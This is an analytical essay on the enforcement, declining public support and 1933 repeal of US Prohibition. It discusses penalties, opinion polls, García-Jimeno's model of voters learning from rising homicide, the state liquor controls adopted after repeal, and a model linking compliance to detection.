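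Tapping telephones was a crime under Washington State law, a point central to Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *Olmstead*. If the government breaks the law, he wrote, it "breeds contempt for law". The ruling made it easier to catch the organisers of the trade, whom ordinary raids usually missed, but it also gave people who did not drink a reason to worry about Prohibition. The Supreme Court abandoned the reasoning in that ruling in 1967.

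In March 1929 Congress passed the Increased Penalties Act, usually called the Jones Act. It raised the maximum penalty for a first offence of making or selling liquor from six months in prison or a $1,000 fine to five years and $10,000. The same maximum applied to transporting liquor, which had previously carried only a fine of up to $500 for a first offence. Congress added that judges should distinguish casual offenders from commercial ones.

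The Jones Act increased the penalty (F) on paper but did little to increase the chance of punishment (p). A crime that carries five years in prison is a felony, which federal prosecutors had to take to a grand jury. They could charge minor offences themselves by filing a document called an information. The commission found that most prosecutors, with thousands of cases waiting, chose the minor charge, which made bargaining easier. A small seller might therefore get a light fine in a crowded city but years in prison elsewhere for the same offence. The commission listed these "gross inequalities of sentence" among the law's bad effects. The Act may still have frightened some large operators, but a threat of five years in prison is weak when nearly everyone expects a bargain.

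### Whether the law was ever properly tried

Many drys thought that Prohibition had failed only because nobody had enforced it seriously. In 1926 the dry writer D. Leigh Colvin complained that the politicians who controlled appointments had created "the worst form of local option" (quoted in García-Jimeno). TIME (1925) reported that the chairman of the Prohibition Party had made a similar protest to Andrews. He was not convinced that the government's new drive was "a genuine effort to make good", and he saw no sign that friends of the law were replacing the dismissed agents.

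People who blamed Prohibition's failure on poor enforcement had a good case about the early years. The federal enforcement agency was small, and its agents were badly chosen, untrained and often corrupt. The Wickersham Commission agreed that enforcement "made a bad start", and noted that violations had been cautious and fairly easy to handle until soon after 1921. A competent force might have stopped some bootleggers before they built up their organisations.

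Congress could also have afforded more agents. Paying 25,000 agents nationwide, as many as the officers New York had withdrawn, would have cost $57.5 million a year at $2,300 each. That is nearly four times the Bureau's whole 1930 budget, but the federal government was spending over $3 billion a year.

Virginia and Kansas came closest to testing strict enforcement. Virginia had a tough state law, a special enforcement department with its own budget, and good relations with federal agents. Officials there said they had made state enforcement as efficient as they could at a practicable cost. Even so, arrests for drunkenness in Richmond rose by more than a third in five years, and witnesses reported more liquor in circulation. Arrests are an imperfect measure, but the commission found similar evidence in Norfolk and Roanoke.

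Kansas had been dry for over fifty years, and most of its people clearly wanted strict enforcement. A federal survey in 1930 rated conditions "fairly normal" in 101 of its 105 counties, but they were "bad", or at best "fair", in its main cities and mining areas. The commission treated Kansas as a disappointment because deaths from alcohol had returned to their 1917 level. Prohibition's supporters could equally cite the county ratings as evidence that enforcement worked tolerably well in most of the state. But Kansas already had the public support that they hoped enforcement would create elsewhere.

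The later federal record is not encouraging for the drys either. By 1930 the Bureau had its largest budget so far, better agents and the lowest turnover in enforcement posts since 1920, yet deaths from alcoholism had held steady in the late 1920s. Enforcement may have kept them from rising further. By García-Jimeno's figures, the authorities seized about 74 million gallons in the year to June 1930, but that total includes mash, the fermenting mixture that yields only a small fraction of its volume in spirits.

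The commission argued that enforcement hardly affected the supply, because people with money could buy good whiskey almost anywhere at prices they did not find extravagant. This understates what enforcement achieved. If whiskey really cost more than twice as much as before the war, even after inflation, the risks to sellers had probably raised its price. More agents might have raised the price and reduced drinking further, but García-Jimeno's estimates suggest that they might also have led to more killings.

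More money could not solve the problem of juries, because the Constitution requires federal jurors to come from the state and district where the crime took place. A Manhattan bootlegger would face a Manhattan jury however many agents Congress hired. More arrests would also have sent more cases to courts that were already offering fines in exchange for guilty pleas. To handle them, Congress would have needed something like a national system of police courts, as well as a national police force. The federal government would then have had to do in every city what the local authorities had refused to do.

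Drys had majorities in both houses of Congress throughout the 1920s but never voted for an enforcement force on that scale. Some expected the demand for liquor to fade without one. But if others held back because they doubted voters would pay for such a force or put up with it, the weak enforcement they complained about was itself a result of limited consent.

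## How opinion turned and the ban was repealed, 1926–1933

In 1928 the ban looked permanent. Herbert Hoover, who had promised to uphold it, easily won the presidential election against Alfred E. Smith, who as governor of New York had signed the repeal of the state's enforcement law in 1923. The result was not clear evidence of support for the ban, since Smith was also the first Catholic nominated for president by a major party and the economy was booming under the Republicans. But supporters of the ban also did well in the congressional races, and by the usual count they now held about 80 of the 96 seats in the Senate and three-quarters of the House.

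Repeal needed the approval of 36 of the 48 states, so any thirteen could block it. The lawyer Clarence Darrow, who opposed Prohibition, remarked that thirteen dry states with fewer people than New York could hold up repeal until Halley's Comet came back. In the 1930 census, the thirteen least populous states had about 5.8 million people, compared with 12.6 million in New York and 123 million in the whole country. In principle, states with less than 5% of the population could keep the ban in force. The Anti-Saloon League had chosen a constitutional amendment because so small a minority could prevent its repeal.

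Yet Congress proposed repeal a little over four years after Hoover's victory, and the states approved it in less than ten months. The main explanations are that voters learned of the harm the ban did, that the Depression made the taxes and jobs from legal liquor attractive, and that a few rich opponents paid for a campaign against the ban.

### Referendums and polls

Some voters had turned against the ban well before 1928. Eight states held votes on liquor in November 1926. New Yorkers voted about three to one to ask Congress to relax the Volstead Act. Wets also won in Illinois, Nevada, Wisconsin and Montana, but lost in California, Colorado and Missouri.

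The dry states then began to change sides. By the end of 1932, according to García-Jimeno, nine more states had dropped their enforcement laws: Arizona, California, Colorado, Louisiana, Michigan, New Jersey, North Dakota, Oregon and Washington. Californians had voted to keep their law in 1926 but reversed that vote within six years. People in Oregon and Washington had seemed to accept the ban for much of the 1920s.

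The *Literary Digest*, a weekly magazine, tried to measure national opinion by mailing ballots to millions of people. The table gives rounded results.

| Poll | Ballots returned | Enforce the ban | Allow light wine and beer | Repeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1922 | 0.9 million | 39% | 41% | 21% |
| 1930 | 4.8 million | 30% | 29% | 40% |
| 1932 | 4.7 million | 26% | not offered | 74% |

These polls were enormous but badly designed. The magazine took many of its addresses from telephone directories and car registrations, so it missed many poor people. Only about a quarter of the ballots sent out in 1930 came back, and people who resent a law may be more likely to reply than people who are content with it. In 1936 similar methods led the magazine to predict that President Franklin Roosevelt would lose the election, which he won by a landslide.

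A biased poll can still show a trend if the bias stays about the same. Support for outright repeal almost doubled between 1922 and 1930. The jump from 40% to 74% in the next two years is misleading because the 1932 ballot left out the middle option, light wine and beer. If everyone who chose that option in 1930 had picked repeal instead, support for repeal would already have been 69%. Support for enforcement, the only answer that meant roughly the same thing in every poll, fell by nine points from 1922 to 1930 and by four points from 1930 to 1932.

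The 1922 poll also suggests that strict Prohibition never had a majority among the people who answered. Less than three years after the ban took effect, most of them wanted at least beer and wine to be legal. By 1930 many wets had stopped asking for a milder law and wanted the amendment repealed.

### The campaign for repeal

The Association Against the Prohibition Amendment had existed since 1918, but it had little money until the mid-1920s, when it was joined by some very rich men, including Pierre and Irénée du Pont, whose family controlled the chemical company DuPont, and John J. Raskob, an executive at DuPont and General Motors. In 1928 the Association began a large advertising campaign about the ban's harms. It published pamphlets on crime, corruption and the cost of enforcement, and newspapers reprinted much of the material.

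Supporters of Prohibition had long claimed to speak for American women. Pauline Sabin, a New York Republican who had sat on her party's national committee, founded the Women's Organization for National Prohibition Reform in 1929 to disprove this. She had initially supported the ban because she thought it would protect her two sons, but came to believe it taught children contempt for the law. Her organisation claimed over a million members by 1933, considerably more than the Woman's Christian Temperance Union. Joining took little more than a signature, so the number is a poor guide to how many women were active. Still, politicians found it much harder to assume that women would punish them for voting against Prohibition.

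Women had probably never voted as a dry bloc. Some states let women vote before 1920. *Supplement to “The Political Economy of Moral Conflict”* (García-Jimeno, 2016) compares cities in those states with cities elsewhere in the years before national Prohibition, and finds no consistent difference in homicide, drunkenness arrests or police spending.

Organised labour also opposed the ban. In January 1931 the American Federation of Labor set up a committee, led by Federation vice-president Matthew Woll, to change the Volstead Act. Woll told Congress that workers opposed Prohibition. Labour leaders argued that the Eighteenth Amendment was the first to take away a right rather than create or extend one. Repeal therefore had supporters who shared little with the du Ponts.

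### The Wickersham Commission and Rockefeller

Hoover had appointed the Wickersham Commission in 1929, partly in the hope of finding ways to make the ban work. Its January 1931 report confused many readers. In a summary signed by ten of the eleven members, the commission opposed repealing the ban or legalizing beer and wine, and asked for more money for enforcement. But each member also published a separate statement, and most of these were more pessimistic about the ban than the summary. Newton Baker, a former secretary of war, and Monte Lemann, who had refused to sign the summary, wanted repeal. Several others wanted to revise the amendment, either at once or after a further trial.

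Hoover emphasised the summary when he sent the report to Congress, while wets quoted the individual statements and the chapters on corruption and crowded courts. Newspapers made fun of the contradiction. The commission had probably tried to agree on the least divisive conclusion. But Hoover was a dry who had appointed the commission himself, and its report gave his opponents their best evidence.

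The commission proposed that if the country revised the amendment, the new wording should give Congress the power to regulate or prohibit liquor, instead of writing a ban into the Constitution. That distinction was central to the dispute over consent, and Elihu Root had drawn it before the Supreme Court in 1920.

In June 1932 John D. Rockefeller Jr. announced that he now favoured repeal. He had never drunk alcohol, and his family had given generously to the Anti-Saloon League, so supporters of the ban could not dismiss him as a drinker or an ally of the brewers. In a public letter he said he had hoped that public opinion would support the ban, and had "slowly and reluctantly" concluded that it had not. He complained that speakeasies had replaced saloons, that respectable citizens openly broke the law, and that crime had reached a level never seen before.

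Rockefeller was right about the speakeasies and the lawbreaking. But he also wrote that drinking had generally increased, when it had almost certainly fallen, and his claim about crime was at best exaggerated. If a man with his resources believed these things, many ordinary voters probably did too.

Such beliefs lasted long after the campaign. Aaron and Musto argue that repeal "institutionalized this propaganda", so that later historians accepted the wets' portrayal of the drys as fanatics. Research on the anti-liquor movement largely stopped and did not resume until the early 1960s.

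### García-Jimeno's model

Rockefeller changed his mind about what happens when a government bans alcohol, but not about alcohol itself. García-Jimeno built an economic model around that distinction and published the final version in *Econometrica* in 2016.

People in the model differ in two ways. They have moral views about drinking, which change slowly or not at all, and they have beliefs about how much crime a ban will cause, which change as they see results. The central idea can be written in a much simpler form than the full model. A voter supports strict enforcement when

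v > c × h

Here v is how much the voter values a reduction in other people's drinking, h is the number of extra killings per 100,000 people that the voter expects enforcement to cause, and c is how much each killing weighs with the voter. Suppose a firm dry has v = 20, a moderate has v = 8, and c is 4 for both. If they expect half an extra killing, c × h is 2 and both support enforcement. If they come to expect three, c × h is 12, and the moderate turns against enforcement while the firm dry still supports it, even though the moderate's v is still 8.

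Events then follow a loop:

1. The voters of each city choose how hard to enforce the ban, given their moral views and their current beliefs.
2. Enforcement squeezes the liquor market and affects how violent it becomes.
3. Voters see the city's homicide rate and revise their beliefs about what enforcement does.
4. They choose again, and their support for the ban rises or falls.

Homicide varies from year to year for many reasons, so one bad year is only weak evidence against enforcement. Voters in the model use Bayes' rule to revise their beliefs after each piece of evidence. Suppose that homicide is high in 60% of years if enforcement causes killings, but in only 30% of years if it does not. Each bad year then doubles the odds that enforcement is to blame. An optimist who starts out thinking this is 5% likely will put the chance at about 10% after one bad year, 30% after three and 63% after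 five. A sceptic who starts at 30% reaches 63% after only two. Optimists can therefore support a failing policy for years and then abandon it fairly quickly.

How fast people learn whether enforcing the ban causes killings also depends on how strictly their city enforces it. If the police ignore the ban, homicide will be much the same either way, so voters learn nothing. Strict enforcement gives them clearer evidence, but more people die if the sceptics are right.

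The 2011 draft of the study estimated that drys and wets initially disagreed strongly about the morality of drinking, but that nearly everyone was extremely optimistic about the ban's effect on crime, drys even more than wets. That would help explain why the ban passed so easily and why so many of its supporters later felt misled.

### What the figures show

García-Jimeno fitted the model to yearly data on homicides, drunkenness arrests and police spending in 66 cities from 1911 to 1936. He measured moral views with an index of "wetness" that combined the share of churchgoers in faiths that tolerated drinking (such as Catholicism and Lutheranism), the share of residents who were not native-born whites, and the share aged 15 to 44. He measured opinion with referendum results from more than 2,000 counties, including the votes on repeal.

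In the published results, García-Jimeno attributes a 15% increase in the homicide rate to enforcing Prohibition. As voters learned about this effect, cities eased enforcement, and the liquor market recovered to 60% of its size before the ban. Miron and Zwiebel similarly estimate 60–70%, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both studies rely partly on drunkenness arrests.

After years of Prohibition, the wet share of the vote was about 13 percentage points higher than before it in the average county, and almost 25 points higher in the cities. The regional averages come from the García-Jimeno draft and are weighted by population.

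| Region | Wet vote before the ban | Later rise |
|---|---|---|
| South | 46% | about 10 points |
| West | 45% | about 20 points |
| Midwest | just over 50% | about 20 points |
| Northeast | just over 50% | about 30 points |

The shift was most striking in the West, which began as dry as the South but moved twice as far, to a wet majority of nearly two-thirds.

Some of the change in the vote may not reflect a change in opinion. Most of the earlier votes were on state laws, while many of the later ones were on the national amendment. Ohioans showed in 1919 that people could vote against a national ban while keeping a state one. New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania held no liquor referendum before Prohibition, so the early figure for the Northeast leaves out some of the wettest places in the country. If the later figure includes them, the true rise in the Northeast was less than 30 points.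 Discouraged drys may also have stayed home in the later votes.

The pattern across counties is harder to explain in other ways. The wet vote grew more where the population was initially wetter. A county one standard deviation above the average on the index gained about 6 extra points. The model predicts this because a city with many drinkers had a larger illegal market, so it suffered more violence for the same amount of policing. In the ninth year of a ban, a city that scored a tenth of a point higher on the index than another had seen its homicide rate rise by about 3.3 more per 100,000.

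Wet cities also ended up with a kind of enforcement they did not want. Relative to their previous spending, they spent less on police than dry cities in the early years, but they could not cut back as quickly later. García-Jimeno suggests that they could not fight gangsters without also raiding the liquor trade, because the two were so closely tied.

In a large group of cities covered by the FBI, the average murder rate fell from 8.6 per 100,000 in 1930–33 to 6.5 in 1934–36, after repeal. A separate estimate, based on death records, is that repeal reduced homicide by 4.6 per 100,000 in a city of average wetness but by only 0.2 in the driest city. The economic recovery in the same years might also have reduced crime, but it would explain the overall fall better than the difference between wet and dry cities.

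### How far to trust the model

The 15% figure depends on the model's assumptions, and a simpler comparison gives a much less clear result. When García-Jimeno compares homicide rates before and during bans without the full model, the increase in the eighth year is 2.4 per 100,000, with a standard error of 2.3, which could easily arise by chance. *Violence and the U.S. Prohibition of Drugs and Alcohol* also links enforcement to homicide, but Owens found almost no average effect in her work on state bans.

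His measure of enforcement is also rough. Police budgets pay for catching burglars as well as bootleggers, and a city could raise its budget while telling its officers to leave speakeasies alone. But general growth in city spending should affect fire departments too, and their spending did not differ between wet and dry cities in the same way. This suggests that the pattern in police spending had something to do with liquor.

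Another difficulty is the assumption that the ban did not change people's taste for alcohol. He tested this with cities that were already dry when a neighbouring state also banned liquor. The new ban made smuggling harder but gave people in those cities no new reason to dislike drink. When the dry share of a state's border rose by a typical amount, drunkenness arrests fell by about a tenth. So a shrinking supply can explain the fall in arrests without any change in taste. The result is clear in the full sample of 245 cities but disappears in the 66 on which he fitted the model.

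Voters in the model also learn only from homicide. Real voters saw bribed policemen, bargain days and neighbours blinded by bad liquor, and many knew about murder mainly from newspapers that exaggerated it. The model convincingly explains how people with fixed moral views could turn against a ban, but the idea that homicide alone persuaded them is less convincing.

The final part of the study asks what would have happened under different conditions. The 2011 draft describes these results:

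- **No learning.** With fixed beliefs, the model fits the record much less well, which supports the claim that changing beliefs mattered.
- **Less optimism at the start.** Cities would have enforced the ban less strictly. There would have been a smaller rise in crime in the 1920s, but public opinion would have changed more slowly.
- **A more polarised country.** People would have learned faster, and more of them would have died. City policy responded closely to local opinion, so very dry cities would presumably have enforced harder and produced clearer evidence.
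- **Less power for the median voter.** If local policy had drifted away from what the typical resident wanted, enforcement would have revealed more or less about crime than it did, and the pace of learning would have changed with it.

In the model, people who doubt a ban from the start tend to enforce it half-heartedly, so it does less harm and lasts longer. By that logic, Prohibition might have lasted longer if Americans had been less optimistic about it in 1919.

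### The Depression, taxes and rich donors

The rival explanation is that the country needed tax revenue and jobs. The income tax had helped the drys in 1913 because it could replace liquor taxes. But revenue from federal taxes on personal and corporate income fell from about $2.4 billion in the year ending June 1930 to about $750 million three years later. About a quarter of workers had no job by early 1933, and repeal offered the prospect of work for brewers, coopers, truck drivers and waiters. One newsreel predicted 500,000 new jobs.

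In the year to June 1935, the first full fiscal year after repeal, liquor taxes raised about $410 million, roughly a quarter of the fall in income tax revenue.

García-Jimeno tested the revenue argument with the accounts of more than 120 cities. If strained public finances turned voters against the ban, cities with larger deficits should have voted more heavily against it. He found no connection, whether he used deficits in 1928, deficits in 1931 or the change between them. But the test is seriously limited. Liquor taxes went mainly to the federal and state governments, so a voter worried about public finances had no special reason to look at the city's budget. The slump also hit the entire country, and comparing cities cannot reveal an effect that was the same in all of them.

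The timing is better evidence that the Depression did not create the wet majority. Wets were winning referendums in 1926, when money and work were plentiful. In the *Literary Digest* poll of spring 1930, before income tax revenue began to collapse, only 30% of respondents wanted to enforce the ban. The Depression probably enlarged that majority and made the question more urgent.

Rich donors also had a financial motive. Members of the du Pont family suggested that liquor taxes might let Congress cut the income tax or even abolish it, and critics have accused them of buying repeal for this purpose. Kyvig gives more weight to their constitutional objections and their fear of federal power. But Congress raised the top income tax rate from 25% to 63% in 1932 and did not lower it after repeal.

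Money can explain how much publicity the wets had in 1930, but not why people had already begun to agree with them. The Association's big advertising campaign started two years after the 1926 referendums. Rich donors, including Rockefeller, had backed the drys too. Donors probably had more influence inside the Democratic Party. Raskob became its national chairman in 1928, helped pay its bills, and spent the next four years pressing it to support repeal.

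### Congress changes its mind

In the summer of 1932 the Democrats promised outright repeal. The Republicans proposed a new amendment that would let each state choose while keeping some federal control. Roosevelt won in November by a huge margin, mostly because of the Depression, and the Democrats made large gains in Congress.

Yet the outgoing Congress proposed repeal. Until 1933, members elected in November took their seats the following March at the earliest, so the House elected in 1930 was still sitting. It voted on the question three times in less than a year.

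| Date | Proposal | Yes–no | Share voting yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1932 | Take up an amendment to return control of liquor to the states | 187–227 | 45% |
| December 1932 | Propose repeal | 272–144 | 65% |
| February 1933 | Propose repeal | 289–121 | 70% |

The December vote fell six short of two-thirds. The membership had barely changed since March, so most of the swing came from members changing sides. They had just seen voters elect a wet president and approve wet measures in state after state. Some had also lost their seats and no longer needed to fear the Anti-Saloon League. Members now feared wet voters more than dry ones, so the League's method of electoral pressure worked against it.

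John J. Blaine, a Republican senator from Wisconsin, introduced the successful resolution, often called the Blaine Act. The Senate removed a clause that would have let Congress go on regulating saloons, then passed the resolution by 63 to 23. The House passed it on February 20, 1933. García-Jimeno shows that the parties no longer voted alike. In 1917 about 69% of each party had voted for the ban, but in 1933 House Democrats favoured repeal by 179 to 32 (85%) and House Republicans by 109 to 89 (55%).

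### Beer comes back first

In March 1933, before the states had ratified repeal, Roosevelt asked Congress to legalize beer. The 0.5% alcohol limit came from the Volstead Act, not the Eighteenth Amendment, so a bare majority in Congress could change it. Congress passed the Cullen-Harrison Act within days, and Roosevelt signed it on March 22.

The Act allowed beer and light wine of up to 3.2% alcohol by weight, which is about 4% by volume, on the theory that drinks of this strength were not intoxicating. It taxed beer at $5 a barrel, or about 16 cents a gallon. Sales began on April 7, but only in the twenty or so states whose own laws then permitted them.

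Poelmans and Taylor (2022) argue in *Adjusting the Lights* that Prohibition was imposed and lifted gradually, and the beer law is a good example. For eight months, people in New York could lawfully buy beer while the Eighteenth Amendment was still in force. Congress could have allowed this in any year since 1920, but the dry majorities of the 1920s chose not to, even though many voters resented the loss of beer more than anything else about the ban.

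### The state conventions

Congress sent repeal to specially elected state conventions rather than to the state legislatures, which had ratified every earlier amendment. The Constitution allows either method. Wets distrusted the legislatures because rural areas had more seats than their population warranted and members still feared the dry lobby.

Conventions also offered a way around *Hawke v. Smith*, the 1920 ruling against referendums on ratification, because voters could elect delegates who had already said how they would vote. Lawyers allied with the wets drafted a model bill, and many states used it. Candidates generally ran as wets or drys, often on statewide slates. The delegates then met, sometimes for less than a day, and voted as they had promised, so in practice each state's election of delegates was a referendum on repeal.

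Statewide slates removed the advantage of rural districts because every vote counted equally. They also made the conventions look more united than the voters were, because a slate that won 60% of a statewide vote could take every seat. New York's delegates approved repeal by 150 to 0 and Michigan's by 99 to 1.

The popular vote on repeal is a better guide to opinion. About 21 million people voted, roughly 73% of them for repeal. That is close to the *Literary Digest*'s 74%, though the match was probably partly luck, given how the magazine chose its sample. Turnout was about half that of the 1932 presidential election, partly because some states held no vote. South Carolina voted against repeal, and about 70% of North Carolina's voters voted against holding a convention.

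Darrow's small states did not block repeal. Ten of the thirteen smallest were among the first 36 to ratify, including Wyoming, where 76% of voters had backed prohibition in the 1910s. The 36th state was Utah, where most people belonged to the Mormon church, which opposed drinking. Its convention voted 20 to 0 for repeal on December 5, 1933.

A voter could support prohibition in their own state and still vote to end the national ban. Section 2 of the Twenty-first Amendment forbids anyone to bring alcohol into a state in violation of its laws, so a state could stay dry with constitutional protection against imports. The 73% vote for repeal therefore measures opposition to a national ban, and more than the remaining 27% supported some kind of prohibition.

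## What replaced the ban, and the argument over why it failed

The Twenty-first Amendment ended the national ban without creating a national system of liquor control. Each state had to decide whether to allow alcohol and, if so, who could sell it, where and when. Bootleggers and speakeasies already supplied every large city, so if a state set its taxes too high or its rules too strict, drinkers could keep buying from them.

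### State shops and private licences

Many legislatures used *Toward Liquor Control*, a plan that John D. Rockefeller Jr. had paid for. His adviser Raymond Fosdick wrote it with Albert Scott, and they published it in October 1933. According to Levine and Reinarman, it repeated nearly all the main recommendations of the Committee of Fifty, which opposed prohibition and had studied the liquor problem about thirty years earlier. Both groups thought that whether people obeyed a liquor law mattered more than what it contained. They wanted rules that officials could keep adjusting and advised governments to sell alcohol themselves where possible.

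Fosdick and Scott preferred a state monopoly, in which a public authority would run shops selling spirits, wine and any beer above 3.2% alcohol for customers to drink elsewhere. A private seller earns more by selling more, which gives him a reason to break the rules and buy political protection, but a clerk on a fixed salary has no such reason. Rockefeller wrote in the foreword that nobody could hope to control the trade until "the profit motive is eliminated".

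Fosdick and Scott proposed licensing for states that did not want to run shops. A single nonpartisan board would license private sellers throughout the state and ban "tied houses", which were bars that a brewer or distiller owned or bound by exclusive contract. Brewers had financed many of the old saloons, and a saloonkeeper in debt to his brewer had good reason to push beer. Many states also required producers to sell through independent wholesalers, so that a brewer could not sell directly to a bar.

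The Institute of Public Administration, a research body that Rockefeller had funded, turned both plans into model laws. One of the drafters estimated that 15 states copied the monopoly law almost word for word and that many more started from the licensing law.

The new state rules were detailed. Many states allowed spirits only in real restaurants, and some specified the size of the kitchen. States also regulated the number of doors, the decorations and the distance from a school or church, and several banned the word "saloon" from signs. Grocers could sell beer almost everywhere. By 1941 Americans drank most of their alcohol away from where they bought it, usually at home.

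Some places stayed dry. Mississippi kept its statewide ban until 1966. In 1973, 545 of 3,073 US counties, or about 18%, still banned all sales of spirits, and 672 banned selling them by the glass. Illinois passed a law in 1933 that let neighbourhoods vote themselves dry, and Harcourt reports that more than 15% of Chicago had done so by early 1999. These votes closed bars and liquor stores but left people free to drink at home, much as most state bans had before 1917.

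### Compliance and drinking after repeal

After repeal, the liquor trade mostly obeyed the rules, although dry campaigners had always said that nobody could make it do so. Levine and Reinarman report that almost all bars stopped serving at the required hour and followed the rules on food, tables and signs. Sales to people under the legal drinking age were the main exception.

Sellers obeyed largely because they had a licence to lose. Suppose a licensed bar makes a profit of $5,200 a year, like the speakeasy in the earlier example, and could make another $500 by serving after hours. If doing so carries a one-in-five chance each year that officials will catch it and revoke its licence, the expected cost is $1,040 in lost profit in the first year alone. The owner will close on time even if he thinks the rule is silly. A bar also has a fixed address and an open door, so inspectors can check it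 easily, and owners who have paid for a licence have a reason to report unlicensed competitors. Obedience after 1933 is therefore weak evidence that sellers accepted the new rules as rightful, since the states had made it profitable to cooperate.

Legal sales probably reduced violence too. In a study of cities from 1933 to 1936, Jacks and his co-authors associate repeal with a 14.7% fall in the homicide rate, though these cities, like the counties in their study of infant deaths, did not go wet at random. García-Jimeno similarly estimates that enforcing the ban had raised homicide by 15%.

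Americans drank less for a long time after repeal. The figures below, from Levine and Reinarman, give gallons of pure alcohol per person aged 15 or over.

| 1910 | 1915 | 1935 | 1945 | 1960 | 1970 | 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The 1935 figure is probably too low because people were still buying from bootleggers. By 1960 the illegal trade was much smaller. Americans were far richer than they had been in 1910, but they drank almost a quarter less.

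The historian Jack Blocker, who wrote the Skeptic article, thinks growing up under Prohibition made a generation drink less. In 1939, 42% of people told pollsters they did not drink, and the share was still 38% in 1960. But no comparable polls exist from before the ban, so these figures cannot show that the ban made people abstain. Levine and Reinarman give more credit to state controls, the Depression and the Second World War.

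Drinking also fell in countries that never had a ban. Australia tightened its controls in the early twentieth century but kept sales legal. Cirrhosis deaths there fell from 9.15 per 100,000 people in 1912 to 3.83 in 1933 and stayed low for another twenty years. Americans might also have drunk less under similar controls, although it is hard to know whether Congress would have passed them.

### Testing the explanations

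Blocker regards Prohibition as a partial public health success and a political failure. The political failure needs explaining because a rule that reduces harm usually keeps some supporters. Writers have proposed five main explanations, and each implies something different about the historical record.

| Explanation | What the record should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| Most people never accepted the ban | Heavy evasion and wet votes almost everywhere from the start |
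| People accepted it, then changed their minds as costs appeared | Support falling before the slump, and falling most where the costs were highest |
| It covered too much | Lasting support for a ban that spared beer and wine |
| It had too little money | Better results and steadier support where officials tried hardest |
| The Depression killed it | Stable support until 1929, and few repeals in places that were still prosperous |

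Writers who think the country never accepted the ban usually point to personal freedom. *The Creation of the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism* quotes a commission on alcoholism that concluded many Americans experienced the ban as an "intolerable abridgement of personal freedom". That describes New York and Chicago well, but not the states where voters had approved bans by large majorities before 1919, or Oregon and Washington, where enforcement had reasonable local support for much of the 1920s.

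The idea that people changed their minds fits the votes better. García-Jimeno found that the wet vote rose almost everywhere, and most in wet cities, where the illegal trade was largest. Blocker objects that voters had heard for years about crime and federal overreach and still elected Hoover in 1928. He treats that election as the best evidence that the ban kept its support until the crash. But the economy was booming and Hoover's opponent was Catholic, so the election is a poor test of opinion on liquor. In 1926, eight states asked voters about liquor alone, and wets won in five. Opinion was shifting before the economy collapsed, though not yet fast enough to worry Congress.

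It is harder to judge whether the ban covered too much. Blocker thinks that in 1933 a milder ban could possibly have met the demand for jobs and taxes while still controlling the most dangerous drinks. The *Literary Digest* polls offer some support for this view. In 1922, 80% of respondents wanted either strict enforcement or a ban that allowed light wine and beer, and about a fifth wanted repeal. By 1930, the share who wanted either form of ban had fallen to 59%. Legalising beer in the early 1920s might have satisfied many people who later voted to end the ban altogether.

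The wide ban also suppressed beer, the drink its moderate opponents most wanted, more than any other. In 1916 the country had about 1,300 breweries making full-strength beer, and ten years later it had no legal ones. In 1925, a worker who had voted against whiskey could find it easier to get than beer.

Norway tried something close to the milder rule. It banned spirits and, for a few years, fortified wine, but left beer and table wine legal. About 62% of voters approved the ban in a 1919 referendum, but about 56% rejected it in 1926, after years of smuggling and of doctors prescribing alcohol freely. Wine-exporting countries had also pressured Norway by threatening its fish trade, so its experience is not a clean test. It does show that leaving beer legal was not enough by itself to keep a ban popular.

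Drys blamed low budgets, but the results in Virginia and Kansas were not encouraging, and a Congress with dry majorities set those budgets. Blocker adds a good reason to doubt that weak enforcement cost the ban its support. Some voters drank and also voted dry, which they could do only because the law rarely affected them. Stricter enforcement would have forced them to choose. It might have won over some people tired of corruption, but it would also have given many comfortable drinkers their first personal reason to want repeal.

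### The Depression

Blocker argues that "an abrupt and radical shift in context killed Prohibition". The campaign for repeal in 1932 and 1933 was mostly about taxes and jobs. Drys had spent years claiming that the ban brought prosperity, so they had little to say when prosperity ended. *Alcohol as cultural asset* also attributes repeal to the slump rather than to the illegal trade. It describes a choice between introducing an income tax and taxing legal alcohol, but the country had had an income tax since 1913, so this cannot be quite right.

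Blocker's best evidence comes from polls in the late 1930s, which found that about two-fifths of Americans still supported national Prohibition. Only 27% of voters had opposed repeal in 1933. The comparison is uncertain because early polls were rough and turnout in 1933 was low, but it suggests that some people who supported the ban voted to end it, or did not vote, because the country was in trouble.

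Experience abroad counts against a purely economic explanation. Most of the Canadian provinces that went dry around the First World War had replaced their bans with government liquor stores by 1927, two years before the crash. Norway had also voted to end its ban by then. Illegal trade and lost revenue were enough to end those bans without a depression, although repealing them did not require the support of two-thirds of a federal legislature and three-quarters of the states.

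That requirement helps explain why both accounts seem partly right. Changing opinion had probably produced a majority for looser liquor laws by the late 1920s. The Depression enlarged that majority and removed many of the politicians who opposed it. In March 1932, more than two years into the slump, the House still refused to consider returning control of liquor to the states, but after the November election most of its members voted for repeal. Without the Depression, repeal would probably have come later, perhaps after a compromise on beer. The ban probably could not have lasted indefinitely while the large states refused to enforce it.

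### When people stop reporting violations

Public opinion affects enforcement in a way that votes do not show, because the police see only a small share of offences and depend on other people to report the rest. *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2017) models this dependence mathematically.

Each person in the model has a preferred level of some harmful activity, such as drug use or tax evasion. People choose how much of it to do and then meet a partner at random. They lose out when they depart from their own preference, when their behaviour differs from their partner's, and when other people's behaviour harms them. The law sets a limit, and anyone caught exceeding it pays a fine and must cut back to the limit.

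A law-abiding person gains by reporting a partner who is over the limit, because the partner then has to behave more as she does. Someone who is breaking the law keeps quiet, since an investigation would expose her too. If the police find a share q of offences unaided, and a share s of people obey the law, the chance of being caught is

p = q + (1 − q) × s

Suppose q is 2%. When 90% of people obey, an offender has about a 90% chance of being caught. When only 30% obey, the chance is 31%, and doubling what the police find for themselves, from 2% to 4%, raises it only to 33%. The real odds in the 1920s were lower, because most people who knew about a speakeasy never reported it, whether or not they drank themselves. But the link between obedience and detection still matters. In the earlier, simpler model of lawbreaking, acceptance works by raising m, a person's own unwillingness to break the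 rule. Here widespread obedience also raises p, the chance of being caught, so when acceptance falls, p falls too.

A milder law can therefore reduce the harmful behaviour more than a strict one. In an invented example, 100 people all obey a limit of five drinks a week and have four on average. If the limit is one drink, 40 people obey and have one each, while the other 60 ignore the law and have seven each, so the average rises to 4.6. In the model, a slightly looser limit can tip a society from widespread lawbreaking to full obedience, because each person who starts obeying becomes a possible informer. A very loose limit does little good either, so the best limit is in between.

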